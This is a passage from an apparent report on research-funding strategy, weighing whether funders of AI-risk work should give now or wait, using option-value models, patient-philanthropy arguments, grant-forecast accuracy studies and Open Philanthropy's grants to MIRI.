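Nobody appears to have asked the same 22 people again, so we have only indirect evidence on whether later events changed their views. AI has progressed faster than either side's profession expected, including at the Mathematical Olympiad, but by the participants' own account such results should hardly change their estimates. The median sceptic would not have changed her estimate at all if AI solved novel mathematical problems, and both groups already expected powerful AI this century.

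The AI Impacts surveys also show forecasts of timing changing while forecasts of danger stayed the same. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, while the expected arrival date moved 14 years earlier. Superforecasters used to expect general AI later than experts did, but now expect it at about the same time or slightly earlier. On the institute's panel, superforecasters gave 2047 and experts gave 2050. There is no comparable evidence that the two groups' forecasts of danger have converged.

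## When waiting is worth its cost

In the 30% example, a forecaster expected a study to move her forecast to 60% or 15% within a year, which improved her expected Brier score by 0.045. Suppose she is forecasting whether a research project will succeed, and success would do five times as much good as spending the project's budget elsewhere. If we count the good the budget would do elsewhere as 1, funding the project now has an expected net value of 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5.

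If the funder waits for the study, the forecast has a one-third chance of rising to 60%, which would make the project worth 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2. It has a two-thirds chance of falling to 15%. Funding the project would then lose 0.25, so she would spend the money on something else. Waiting is therefore worth a third of 2, or 0.67, before subtracting any losses from delay. This is 0.17 more than funding the project now, and that difference is the option value of waiting.

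Delay may also make the project less useful, for example because the best researchers take other jobs. If a year's delay reduces the payoff by a share d, waiting is worth ⅓ × [3(1 − d) − 1], or about 0.67 − d. That is more than 0.5 only if d is less than one sixth.

If the project pays 10 instead of 5, funding it now is worth 2. After the study, it is worth 5 if the forecast rises to 60% and 0.5 if it falls to 15%, which also averages 2. The funder would go ahead either way, so the study can't improve her decision, and any loss from delay makes waiting the worse choice. The table repeats the calculation for other payoffs. The study improves accuracy by 0.045 in every row.

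| Payoff on success | Best choice without waiting | Value of waiting, before delay costs | Option value | Waiting wins if delay destroys less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Don't fund (0) | 0 | 0 | Never wins |
| 3 | Don't fund (0) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 44% of the payoff |
| 4 | Fund (0.2) | 0.47 | 0.27 | 33% |
| 5 | Fund (0.5) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 17% |
| 6 | Fund (0.8) | 0.87 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 10 | Fund (2) | 2 | 0 | Never wins |

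Option value peaks at 0.33, when the payoff is 3.33 and funding now would just break even. Waiting therefore helps most when the funder is nearly indifferent about a project, and doesn't help when she would make the same decision whatever the study found.

### Irreversible decisions

Economists first worked this out for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that nobody can undo, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. In the simplest version, the owner of a wild valley can develop it now or decide later, when she will know the benefits of each choice. Her option value is

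E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where D and P are the later benefits of development and preservation. The first term is what she expects if she chooses after learning the benefits. The second is what she expects if she has to choose on today's averages. The difference can't be negative, because she is free to ignore what she learns, and it is zero if the same choice is best whatever she learns. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

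Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move to $150 or $50 with equal probability and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable.

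Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the two theories are formally equivalent, since the right to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting. Their measures differ in the factory example, however. If the firm waited a year and learned nothing, it would lose $100 of sales and save only about $73 by paying for the factory later, so the delay would cost about $27 and leave the factory worth about $273. The information is worth about $114, which is Arrow and Fisher's measure. Pindyck's measure subtracts the cost of delay, which leaves a gain of about $86. A funder who compared the $86 with the cost of delay would therefore count that cost twice.

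Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that an investor should commit now if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. For the project that pays 5, that product is two thirds of 0.25, the same 0.17 as before. Only bad news enters the calculation, because a funder who has already paid for the project also benefits if the study is favourable. The hope that a good project will come to look even better is therefore no reason to wait. Bernanke also notes that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon doesn't affect the decision. The funder who was undecided between two theories of AI supervision faces this kind of uncertainty if both theories predict the same results for ten years.

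The option value of waiting can still be large. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, it was best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. The funder in the grant example should also wait until the expected payoff is twice the cost if she loses nothing by delaying. The match is a coincidence, since a less informative study or losses from delay would lower that threshold.

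Waiting is often less safe for a funder than it is in the land example. Leaving the valley wild for a year keeps both choices open, but declining a research grant can have permanent effects. A graduate student who can't get funding in 2026 may enter another field, and work that AI developers needed in 2027 will come too late if it is funded after that. When funding and waiting both rule out later options, irreversibility alone doesn't favour waiting.

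### Saving money until AI is nearer

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that most work on AI risk should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that people will know more later and that money saved now will pay for more work. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have known too little to help, and a new field of study would have been useless for centuries. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) adds that the key to controlling past systems was usually detailed knowledge of how they worked.

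Hanson makes an exception for the case where a single system could suddenly become too powerful to stop, because only work done beforehand would help. Even if such an event were on average two centuries away, it would have a 0.5% chance of happening next year, which he agrees is enough to justify acting. But he expects AI to progress in many small steps, as locomotives and most other technologies have. If AI is about halfway to human level and each step is small, it is very unlikely to cover the other half in five years.

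Hanson's case for waiting depended heavily on his view that human-level AI was at least a century away. The 2026 forecasts in the previous section range from 2 to 24 years for general AI. Hanson said people should start building a field when the time needed to build it roughly matches the time left until they need it. If that takes a decade or two, most of those forecasts imply that people should be building one now. Hanson might well reject the forecasts, since he distrusted the surveys of his day because respondents gave very different dates when asked about people losing their jobs rather than about what machines can do. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had the same problem.

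Gradual progress doesn't prove Hanson right either. In the discussion under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, one participant asked what would happen if AI took years to push humans aside, but that wasn't long enough to work out from scratch how to control it. The reply was that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, rather than time. If so, a funder can safely save her money until the danger is obvious, except that everyone else will probably start spending then too, and her savings may add little once others have hired the available researchers.

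### Investing to give later

Other arguments for waiting don't depend on AI being far away. In the 2020 *Investing to give report* for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, Sjir Hoeijmakers asks whether a donor with $1 million should give it away now or invest it in index funds for ten years. Benjamin Franklin's bequests are an early example of investing to give. According to Founders Pledge, they had grown by 1990 to $5 million for Boston and $2.3 million for Philadelphia.

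Founders Pledge set up a Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021, which held $2 million in late 2024. Its *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* (2024) reports that US shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century, enough to double money roughly every decade. At that rate, waiting a year lowers the cost of the project in the grant example from 1 to 0.93 in today's money. The funder gains 0.065 even when the payoff is 10 and the study can't affect her choice. But a delay that destroys just over 2% of the payoff cancels this gain.

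The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of this approach. In an interview titled *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he argues that donors who wait will have more money and can use knowledge that doesn't exist yet. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) adds a theoretical reason to wait that has nothing to do with forecasting. It models funders who support the same cause but differ in how much they prefer results now. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders spend early and the patient ones spend nothing until later. A patient funder can therefore leave early needs to the impatient funders and save for when their money runs out.

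Waiting to spend money works only if it will still be useful later. Funders of AI-risk work all face the same deadline, however patient they are, because money left over after general AI arrives can't pay for preparations. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a recent defence of waiting, acknowledges that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. If that cost rises faster than 7% a year, investing the money first will buy less risk reduction than spending it now.

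Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who put it in an index fund and earn 7% a year. They would earn the same return as a foundation that held the money for them, so the return alone doesn't justify making them wait. This is a good objection to delaying cash transfers, but a weaker one to delaying research grants, because the people who will eventually benefit can't choose between research now and more research later.

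Some work a donor might support can't wait, because a better forecast in 2028 would come too late to help a clinic that closes this year. Founders Pledge's *Research database*, for example, advertises a Rapid Response Fund to fill urgent gaps left by the suspension of foreign aid.

### Work that has to come early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argues that the right time to do such work depends on the kind of work it is. Someone might spend a decade on the safety of self-improving AI, then learn that other problems mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord calls this difficulty of seeing ahead nearsightedness. He thinks it could plausibly make specific research done now worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

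Other work loses value if people put it off. It is better to notice early that a movement is heading in the wrong direction, and people who learn a skill early can use it for longer. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for lost years. He was least sure about this last reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

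Ord's reasoning also allows some specific research to start early, because that research can show whether a risk is real or give the field enough credibility to attract other researchers. Such work is valuable mainly for its effect on later research, even if nobody uses its results directly. The possibility that its technical approach might become obsolete is therefore a poor reason for a funder to reject it.

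His advice for 2014 was to spend the next decade mainly on strategy, skills and growth, and the following decades more on direct research. He based it on surveys that gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, then 25 to 35 years away. That decade ended in 2024, so even on those dates more of the effort should now go to direct research. An earlier date strengthens the case for this shift, although it may leave little time for research that has to be done in sequence.

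Some long-term work is still worth doing even if AI is expected sooner. The research organisation Forethought, in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, gives the example of building a community of AI safety researchers in China, which would probably take a long time and matter more if AI arrives later. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques, by contrast, are most valuable if AI arrives soon. Forethought warns that some work aimed at a later arrival would lose value if postponed. A funder who expects to have twenty years may therefore need to start some projects now, even though she can postpone others.

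### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turn these considerations into a spending rate. They imagine one funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that general AI goes well. A simplified version of their model is

dM/dt = rM − x,

dR/dt = x^η,

U = ∫ p(t) / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))) dt.

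Money M grows at rate r and shrinks with spending x, which adds to a stock of research R. The chance that AI arrives at time t is p(t), and the fraction after it is the chance that things go well if it does. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, which reaches 50% when research reaches R₀ and rises more steeply around that point when l is larger. The funder chooses yearly spending to maximize U, the overall chance of success. The full model adds spending on influence over AI developers, lets both research and influence lose value with age, and discounts later success by 2% a year.

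Cook and Corlouer set the exponent η at 0.3, so doubling one year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Spending ten years' budget in a single year would produce about twice as much research as one year's budget, while spending it evenly over ten years would produce ten times as much. This is a strong reason not to save everything for the end, but it depends on the exponent, which is a guess.

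The table gives approximate average spending rates from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. Cook and Corlouer estimate that actual spending was at most 3%.

| Date by which general AI has a 50% chance of arriving | Success is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

In the medium case with a 2030 date, the best schedule improves the chance of success by 39% in relative terms compared with a constant 4% a year. Timing hardly matters in the hard case with a 2050 date, where the improvement is less than 2%.

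These rates look more precise than they are. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more." He later drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible and looked for a rule that worked well on average. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best rule with one change was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Those rates are still higher than the rate of spending in 2021, but far below 35%.

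Optimal spending rates are lower in other models. Cook and Corlouer also modelled work that becomes outdated quickly, such as adding safety features to current systems, and found that spending on it should stay at or below about 3% a year if the 50% date is 2040 or 2050. This fits Ord's view that specific work should wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes an earlier model in which it is best to invest everything if general AI is very unlikely within a decade, then spend about 3% a year once its expected date is within a few decades. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reports that the rate never exceeds 5%, even with an early date. One likely reason for the lower rates is that this model includes the value of money left over for other good causes, whereas Cook and Corlouer's counts only the chance that AI goes well.

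Several of the 2022 inputs are now out of date. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, Metaculus put the 50% date for general AI at 2040. In July 2026, its forecast on the harder question was October 2032. That change alone moves a funder towards the top row of the table.

Updating the financial inputs, by contrast, favors slower spending. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion as available to effective altruism, the movement behind much AI-risk funding. Of this, $17 billion was the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. They assumed that money for AI risk was growing by 20% a year because the movement's total had grown from $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's share, the total would have grown by about 6% a year. In their model, slower growth lowers the best spending rate. A smaller budget can lower it too, because the funder may need to save before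 she can reach the steep part of the success curve. Halving the starting budget lowers the model's measure of success from 0.32 to 0.22.

The 2% annual discount rate in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* may be wrong. It mostly represents the risk of disasters other than AI that would make the work useless, and a commenter on the paper's forum version thought it was far too high. A lower rate would favour saving.

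For a funder deciding whether to wait, the model's most important omission is that nobody learns which research is worth doing. Research loses about 3% of its value each year, partly to represent work that turns out to be irrelevant, but the funder can't wait to see whether one approach fails and then fund another. The model therefore includes many disadvantages of delay but leaves out the option value of waiting. Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is that it handles research by others poorly. It also assumes that better AI doesn't make safety research cheaper, which is harder to accept now that AI systems can complete software tasks lasting several hours.

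### When nobody knows the deadline

Bernanke's model includes a known last date for starting a project. If general AI were certain to arrive in 2036 and a project took four years, the funder could wait until 2032, use all the evidence that arrived before then, and still finish on time. With an uncertain deadline, every year of waiting carries some risk that the project will finish too late.

Suppose general AI has the same chance of arriving each year and makes the project worthless if it comes first. The table uses three forecasts from the previous section. For a project that pays 5, the last column shows how long the funder could wait for a study as informative as the one in the grant example before the risk of AI arriving first outweighed the benefit of the study. The calculation leaves out investment returns.

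| Forecast of general AI | Chance each year | Chance within two years | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: about 40% by 2050 | 2.1% | 4% | 8.6 years |
| AI Impacts survey: 50% by 2042 | 4.2% | 8% | 4.2 years |
| Metaculus, harder question: 50% by October 2032 | 10.9% | 21% | 1.6 years |

If all the evidence arrived in the eighth year, waiting for it would barely be worthwhile under the experts' forecast and not worthwhile under the other two. If the yearly chance is low now and rises later, the table overstates the loss from short waits and understates the loss from long ones.

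The calculation also assumes that the study's result is unrelated to the deadline. The two will often be related, because rapid AI progress can show that the research is needed while leaving less time to do it. On the AI Impacts forecast, the chance of arrival within two years is 8%. If all of that risk falls in the one-third of cases where the study is favourable, the risk in those cases is about 25%. The funder would then lose more by waiting two years than she would gain from the study, even though the wait would have been acceptable if the risk were 8% whatever the study found.

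Waiting for a clear warning is the extreme version of this problem. Cook and Corlouer model a "fire alarm" from which the funder learns exactly when general AI will arrive. If she has six months' notice and can spend a tenth of her money in that time, her measure of success rises by 36%. With a year's notice and a fifth of her money, it rises by 56%. But they expect that doubling the budget at that stage would produce only about 4% more research. The model also leaves out false alarms. In the model, the funder should spend more beforehand if she expects an alarm, partly because existing research and influence make last-minute work more productive.

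The timing of a delay matters for AI developers as well. Bostrom (2026) models when to build and release superintelligence. The model considers only the interests of particular people and counts their deaths from other causes during a delay as a harm of waiting. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, but he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. A funder can't apply this directly to grants, because research that would inform the pause has to start before it.

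The study in the example probably overstates how much the funder choosing between 2026 and 2028 would gain from waiting. Earlier estimates put her accuracy gain over those two years at roughly 0.004 to 0.013, far below the study's 0.045. A gain of 0.01 would result if her forecast were equally likely to move from 30% to 40% or 20%. A project that pays 5 still breaks even at 20%, so the evidence has no option value. For a project that pays 4, waiting raises the expected value from 0.2 to 0.3, and she can accept up to a 12.5% loss of payoff from delay. She should then wait if she believes the experts or the AI Impacts survey, and fund the project now if she believes Metaculus.

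## What funders learn about speculative research by waiting and by funding

The estimates of what a funder gains by waiting until 2028 come from forecasts of politics, technology and AI progress. Some grant-makers also forecast the results of their own grants, and a few have checked how accurate those forecasts were.

### One funder's predictions

Open Philanthropy staff can attach predictions, each with a probability and a deadline, to any grant they recommend. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 2,850 predictions they had made by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The predictions included a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 2018, and an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant.

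The average Brier score was 0.217. About half of the predicted events happened, so always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Calibration was good, with calibration error adding only about 0.004 to the score, but discrimination was weak, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. A forecaster could match that discrimination by sorting events into two equal groups, one with a 31% chance of happening and the other with a 69% chance.

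More than half of that discrimination came from the 159 predictions of 30% or less, of which 22% came true, so staff were most informative when they doubted that something would happen. Their predictions were least reliable above 90%, where only five of eight events happened. Eight is a small sample, but if each event had an independent 95% chance of happening, three or more would fail to happen less than 1% of the time.

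Staff made most of these predictions in seconds or minutes. Muehlhauser suggested that people may become well calibrated just by reflecting on how little they know, but that discrimination requires research into each question. Prieto was unsure whether the extra accuracy from that research would be worth the staff time.

Accuracy had no clear relationship with lead time, which was two years or less for about half of the predictions and four years or more for 13%. Prieto suspects that staff avoid long-range questions that look hopeless, the same selection problem that distorts other comparisons between questions. Another possible explanation, he suggests, is that the difficulty of predicting a research project's findings depends on the steps the researchers have to complete rather than on the date. If the project started a year late, its findings would then be as hard to predict as before,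 and a funder who waited through that year would have learned nothing about them.

The true accuracy may be worse than 0.217. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could have been generous to herself in unclear cases. Also, 45% of the predictions that had come due had no true-or-false score, mostly because staff tend to put off scoring until they consider renewing the grant, and these predictions may differ from the scored ones.

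GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends grants in global health, found a similar pattern in a smaller set of forecasts. According to its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), 198 of the 660 forecasts its staff made between 2021 and 2023 had been settled. Events the staff thought likely happened slightly less often than they expected, and events they thought unlikely slightly more often.

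Staff were also too optimistic about when evidence would arrive. In January 2022 they gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, their estimate of a water-treatment programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level. When April came, they had too little new data to update the estimate. A funder who plans to decide in 2028 can have the same problem if the evidence she is waiting for arrives in 2029.

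These records provide little evidence about speculative research. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser 2016) distinguishes grants that depend on fairly tangible outcomes in the near future from grants that depend on speculative forecasts. Most of Open Philanthropy's published examples are of the first kind. The example closest to a test of research quality is a forecast that gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work was "very good" after two years.

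### How well reviewers foresee research results

Better evidence on research comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists give each grant application a percentile score, with 0 as the best. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these scores with the results of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that credited it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and related patents.

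Famous scientists might get both better scores and more citations, so scores could predict citations even if reviewers never read the proposals. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. Grants with scores about ten points worse still had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. So the scores predicted rare successes better than ordinary output, which counts against the common complaint that panels reward only safe work.

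Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. The AUC for telling the more-cited half of the grants from the less-cited half was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

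Fang and colleagues think the studies disagree partly because the earlier one included weak applications, which are easy to tell from strong ones. But a rough calculation suggests that the scores explained little of the variation in citations even in the full data. The average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations. Squaring 0.08 gives about 0.6% of the variation, close to what Fang and colleagues found.

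The two results are compatible because Li and Agha measured the average difference between groups of grants, while Fang and colleagues measured how well a score predicts the result of one grant. A government agency that funds thousands of projects can gain a lot from a small average difference, but a funder with one proposal learns very little from its score.

Both studies cover only grants that the NIH funded, so neither shows how good the rejected research would have been. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the agency then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its grant programmes. The proposal makes sense if reviewers can recognise competent research but can't predict which competent projects will produce important results.

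### Research recognised decades later

Citations collected over a few years may miss some of the most important work. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for ones that attracted little notice for a long time and then became heavily cited. They gave every paper a score for delayed recognition:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ).

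Here cₜ is the number of citations a paper received t years after publication. ℓₜ is the number it would have received that year if its yearly citations had risen in a straight line from the year of publication to its best year. The sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. One that gets no citations for nine years and 20 in the tenth scores 90. If the 20 citations come in the twentieth year instead, after 19 years with none, it scores 190.

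No natural cutoff in the scores separates ordinary papers from neglected ones. Citations to the 15 highest-scoring papers took off between 46 and 101 years after publication, with a median of 67. Citations to a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, on what is now a standard method for simplifying data, took off in 2002. Those to a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide took off in 2007.

These are the most extreme cases in 22 million, and most papers' citations peak early. A few years with little citation are therefore some evidence that a paper won't matter. Late citations can also reflect fashion, not only importance. One of the 15 papers is the 1935 argument by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen about quantum mechanics, which physicists already knew well before its citations rose in 1994.

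The reasons for late recognition are more useful to a funder than the dates. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields. Ke and colleagues give the example of a 1977 study of how a small group split after a conflict. Hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years, until network researchers began using its data to test their methods. Reviewers in 1977 couldn't have predicted that use by examining the paper more carefully, because the field that made it useful barely existed.

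If research is meant to make AI safer by 2036, recognition after 50 years comes too late to help. The funder needs work that AI developers can use before the deadline, so she should give less weight to the hope that a neglected idea will eventually prove important. But the same evidence is a reason not to reject a theoretical project in 2028 because few people cited its first paper.

### Evidence that somebody has to pay for

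The study in the earlier grant example was outside evidence, because it appeared within a year regardless of what the funder did. But much of what a funder wants to know about a research method depends on evidence from funding, which exists only if somebody pays for the work.

The 2026 proposal on supervising advanced AI depends on both kinds. By 2028 the funder will know more about how quickly AI is improving and whether new systems still work like today's, even if she spends nothing. But she will not learn whether the proposed method works unless someone tries it. If nobody does, the researchers may have moved on to something else by then.

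How much a funder gains by waiting depends on who else is funding the work. If an AI company is already testing the method and will publish the results, she can wait for them without paying for the test herself. But if every funder expects another to pay for the first experiment, nobody runs it. The delay then makes all of them worse off, although each seems to be waiting sensibly for more information.

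Investors in new companies often face the same problem. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, argue that a startup's chance of success is low and hard to know until someone invests in it. Investors therefore pay in stages. They fund enough work to learn whether the idea is promising, then either fund the next stage or stop. Like waiting, this keeps the choice open, but it also produces evidence for making that choice.

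### A pilot grant in numbers

Suppose a project has a 5% chance of success, and success would do ten times as much good as spending its budget elsewhere. If the good done by spending the budget elsewhere again counts as 1, funding the whole project is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so the funder should reject it. If no outside evidence about the method is coming, waiting is worth nothing.

Now suppose she can pay for a pilot that costs 0.05. If the method would eventually succeed, the pilot has an 80% chance of a good result. If the method would fail, it has a 10% chance. The overall chance of a good result is

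0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135.

A good pilot result raises the chance of success to 0.04/0.135, or about 30%, and makes the full project worth 1.96. The funder pays for the full project only after a good result, so the pilot is worth 0.135 × 1.96 = 0.265 before subtracting its cost and 0.215 after. A small grant for the pilot is therefore worthwhile, even though the full project would not be worth funding without it.

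The pilot improves her expected Brier score by only 0.009, which is within the 0.004 to 0.013 estimated earlier for a two-year wait on a ten-year question. But the pilot is worth much more to her than a wait that leaves her decision unchanged, because it has a reasonable chance of producing a result strong enough to reverse that decision.

The benefit disappears quickly if early results are poor predictors. Only the pilot's chance of a good result varies in the table.

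| Good result if the method would succeed | Good result if it would fail | Chance of success after a good result | Net value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 0.215 |
| 40% | 10% | 17% | 0.035 |
| 80% | 40% | 10% | −0.05 |

In the second row, the pilot misses most of the methods that would have worked, perhaps because they take longer than the pilot to show results. In the third row, so many bad methods look promising that the full project isn't quite worth funding even after a good result, and the pilot money is wasted. For this project, a pilot can change the decision only if a good result is at least 2.1 times as likely from a method that would succeed as from one that would fail.

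Expert opinion alone may not reach that standard. If funders split grants into two halves using scores as weak as those of the NIH panels, roughly 54% of the highly cited grants and 46% of the others would land in the higher-rated half, a ratio of about 1.2. An experiment with a clear pass or fail can do much better, but foundational research often has no such experiment.

Stopping early can also change what researchers choose to work on. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how to pay someone who can either use a familiar method or explore a new one. It finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and rewards long-run success. Researchers who expect a funder to leave after one disappointing year have a reason to propose work that reliably looks good after a year. So a funder who wants speculative research may have to promise several years of support,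 which gives up some of the benefit of paying in stages.

### The grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy faced these difficulties with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 to prepare for machines more intelligent than people. In 2016 MIRI's main programme, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. For example, it studied how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it can't practically prove or disprove.

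The review was unusually thorough for the size of the grant. MIRI submitted five results from 2015 and 2016 that it considered important. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed parts of this work, and one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, with one clear exception. Open Philanthropy described the output as about what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

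The advisers also doubted that the research would be useful even if it succeeded. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, their poor opinion was weak evidence against the research. But the same argument could be made for a bad programme, so the funder had few ways to tell whether the research was good. The adviser who had thought about these topics longest was also the most optimistic, which could mean that he understood the work better or that he already shared some of MIRI's views.

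Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway, for several reasons. It thought its own judgement might be wrong, and that few other funders would support such unusual research. It expected the grant to bring more people into the field, and it credited MIRI with explaining early on why it might be hard to give AI systems the right goals. These benefits didn't depend on the research succeeding, so the grant was more than a pilot.

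Open Philanthropy expected to reassess the work thoroughly after two years. To keep funding it then, Open Philanthropy would probably need a clearer case for the research, impressive results from a newer machine learning programme, or some other new benefit. These conditions were broad, and it gave much more money before the two years were over.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)*, the new grant was $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy made it mainly because a machine-learning researcher, regarded by others in the field as outstanding, had very favourably reviewed "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, but it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being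 extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had since funded other groups working on AI risk.

The first grant may have contributed little to the evidence that changed Open Philanthropy's mind. MIRI had already presented logical induction to two of the funder's reviewers during the 2016 review, though it hadn't yet written it up. MIRI also expected to raise between $1.6 million and $2 million from other sources that year. Open Philanthropy would probably have seen the finished paper, and could have commissioned the same review, without giving the $500,000. In that case, the decisive evidence was outside evidence that someone else had paid for.

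The next grant was based on less new evidence. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes a grant of $2.65 million over two years and says the pros and cons looked much the same as before. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. A $7.7 million grant in 2020 brought general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million.

By then MIRI had put much of its effort into a different kind of research, which it began in 2017. Outsiders could learn little about this work because from 2018 MIRI kept much of its research private by default, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, to avoid spreading ideas that might be misused. Secrecy makes outside review harder, and a funder who pays in stages needs to see results before deciding on the next stage.

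In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research directions begun in 2017 had made less concrete progress than it expected. Its director, Nate Soares, wrote that they had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the work to make it their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that the institute was scaling the work back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

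The people closest to the newer research needed nearly four years to give up on it, so a funder who waited from 2016 to 2018 would have had to decide before they reached that conclusion. The failure doesn't show that the 2016 reviewers were right, because they had judged Agent Foundations and hadn't seen the newer directions that failed. It also doesn't show that the grants were a mistake, since Open Philanthropy had bet on a small chance of a very large benefit, and most good bets of this kind fail.

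By 2024, MIRI had come to think it very unlikely that anyone, itself included, would solve the technical problem in time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy as its new top priority. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) still supported some technical research, but it believed that catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced AI.

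A funder could have obtained some of the most important evidence without giving MIRI anything, because it came from outside MIRI. The reviewers' strongest objection was that the theory would be of little use if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). Since the review, deep learning has produced most of the progress in AI, and forecasts on Metaculus now put general AI before 2036.

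### When to defer and when to fund early

Waiting makes most sense when evidence from outside the project will decide whether the research matters. Some projects are useful only if future AI systems work in a particular way. A pilot in 2026 can't show whether they will, so the project could go perfectly and still be irrelevant. Waiting is also attractive when other funders are paying for similar work and will publish the results.

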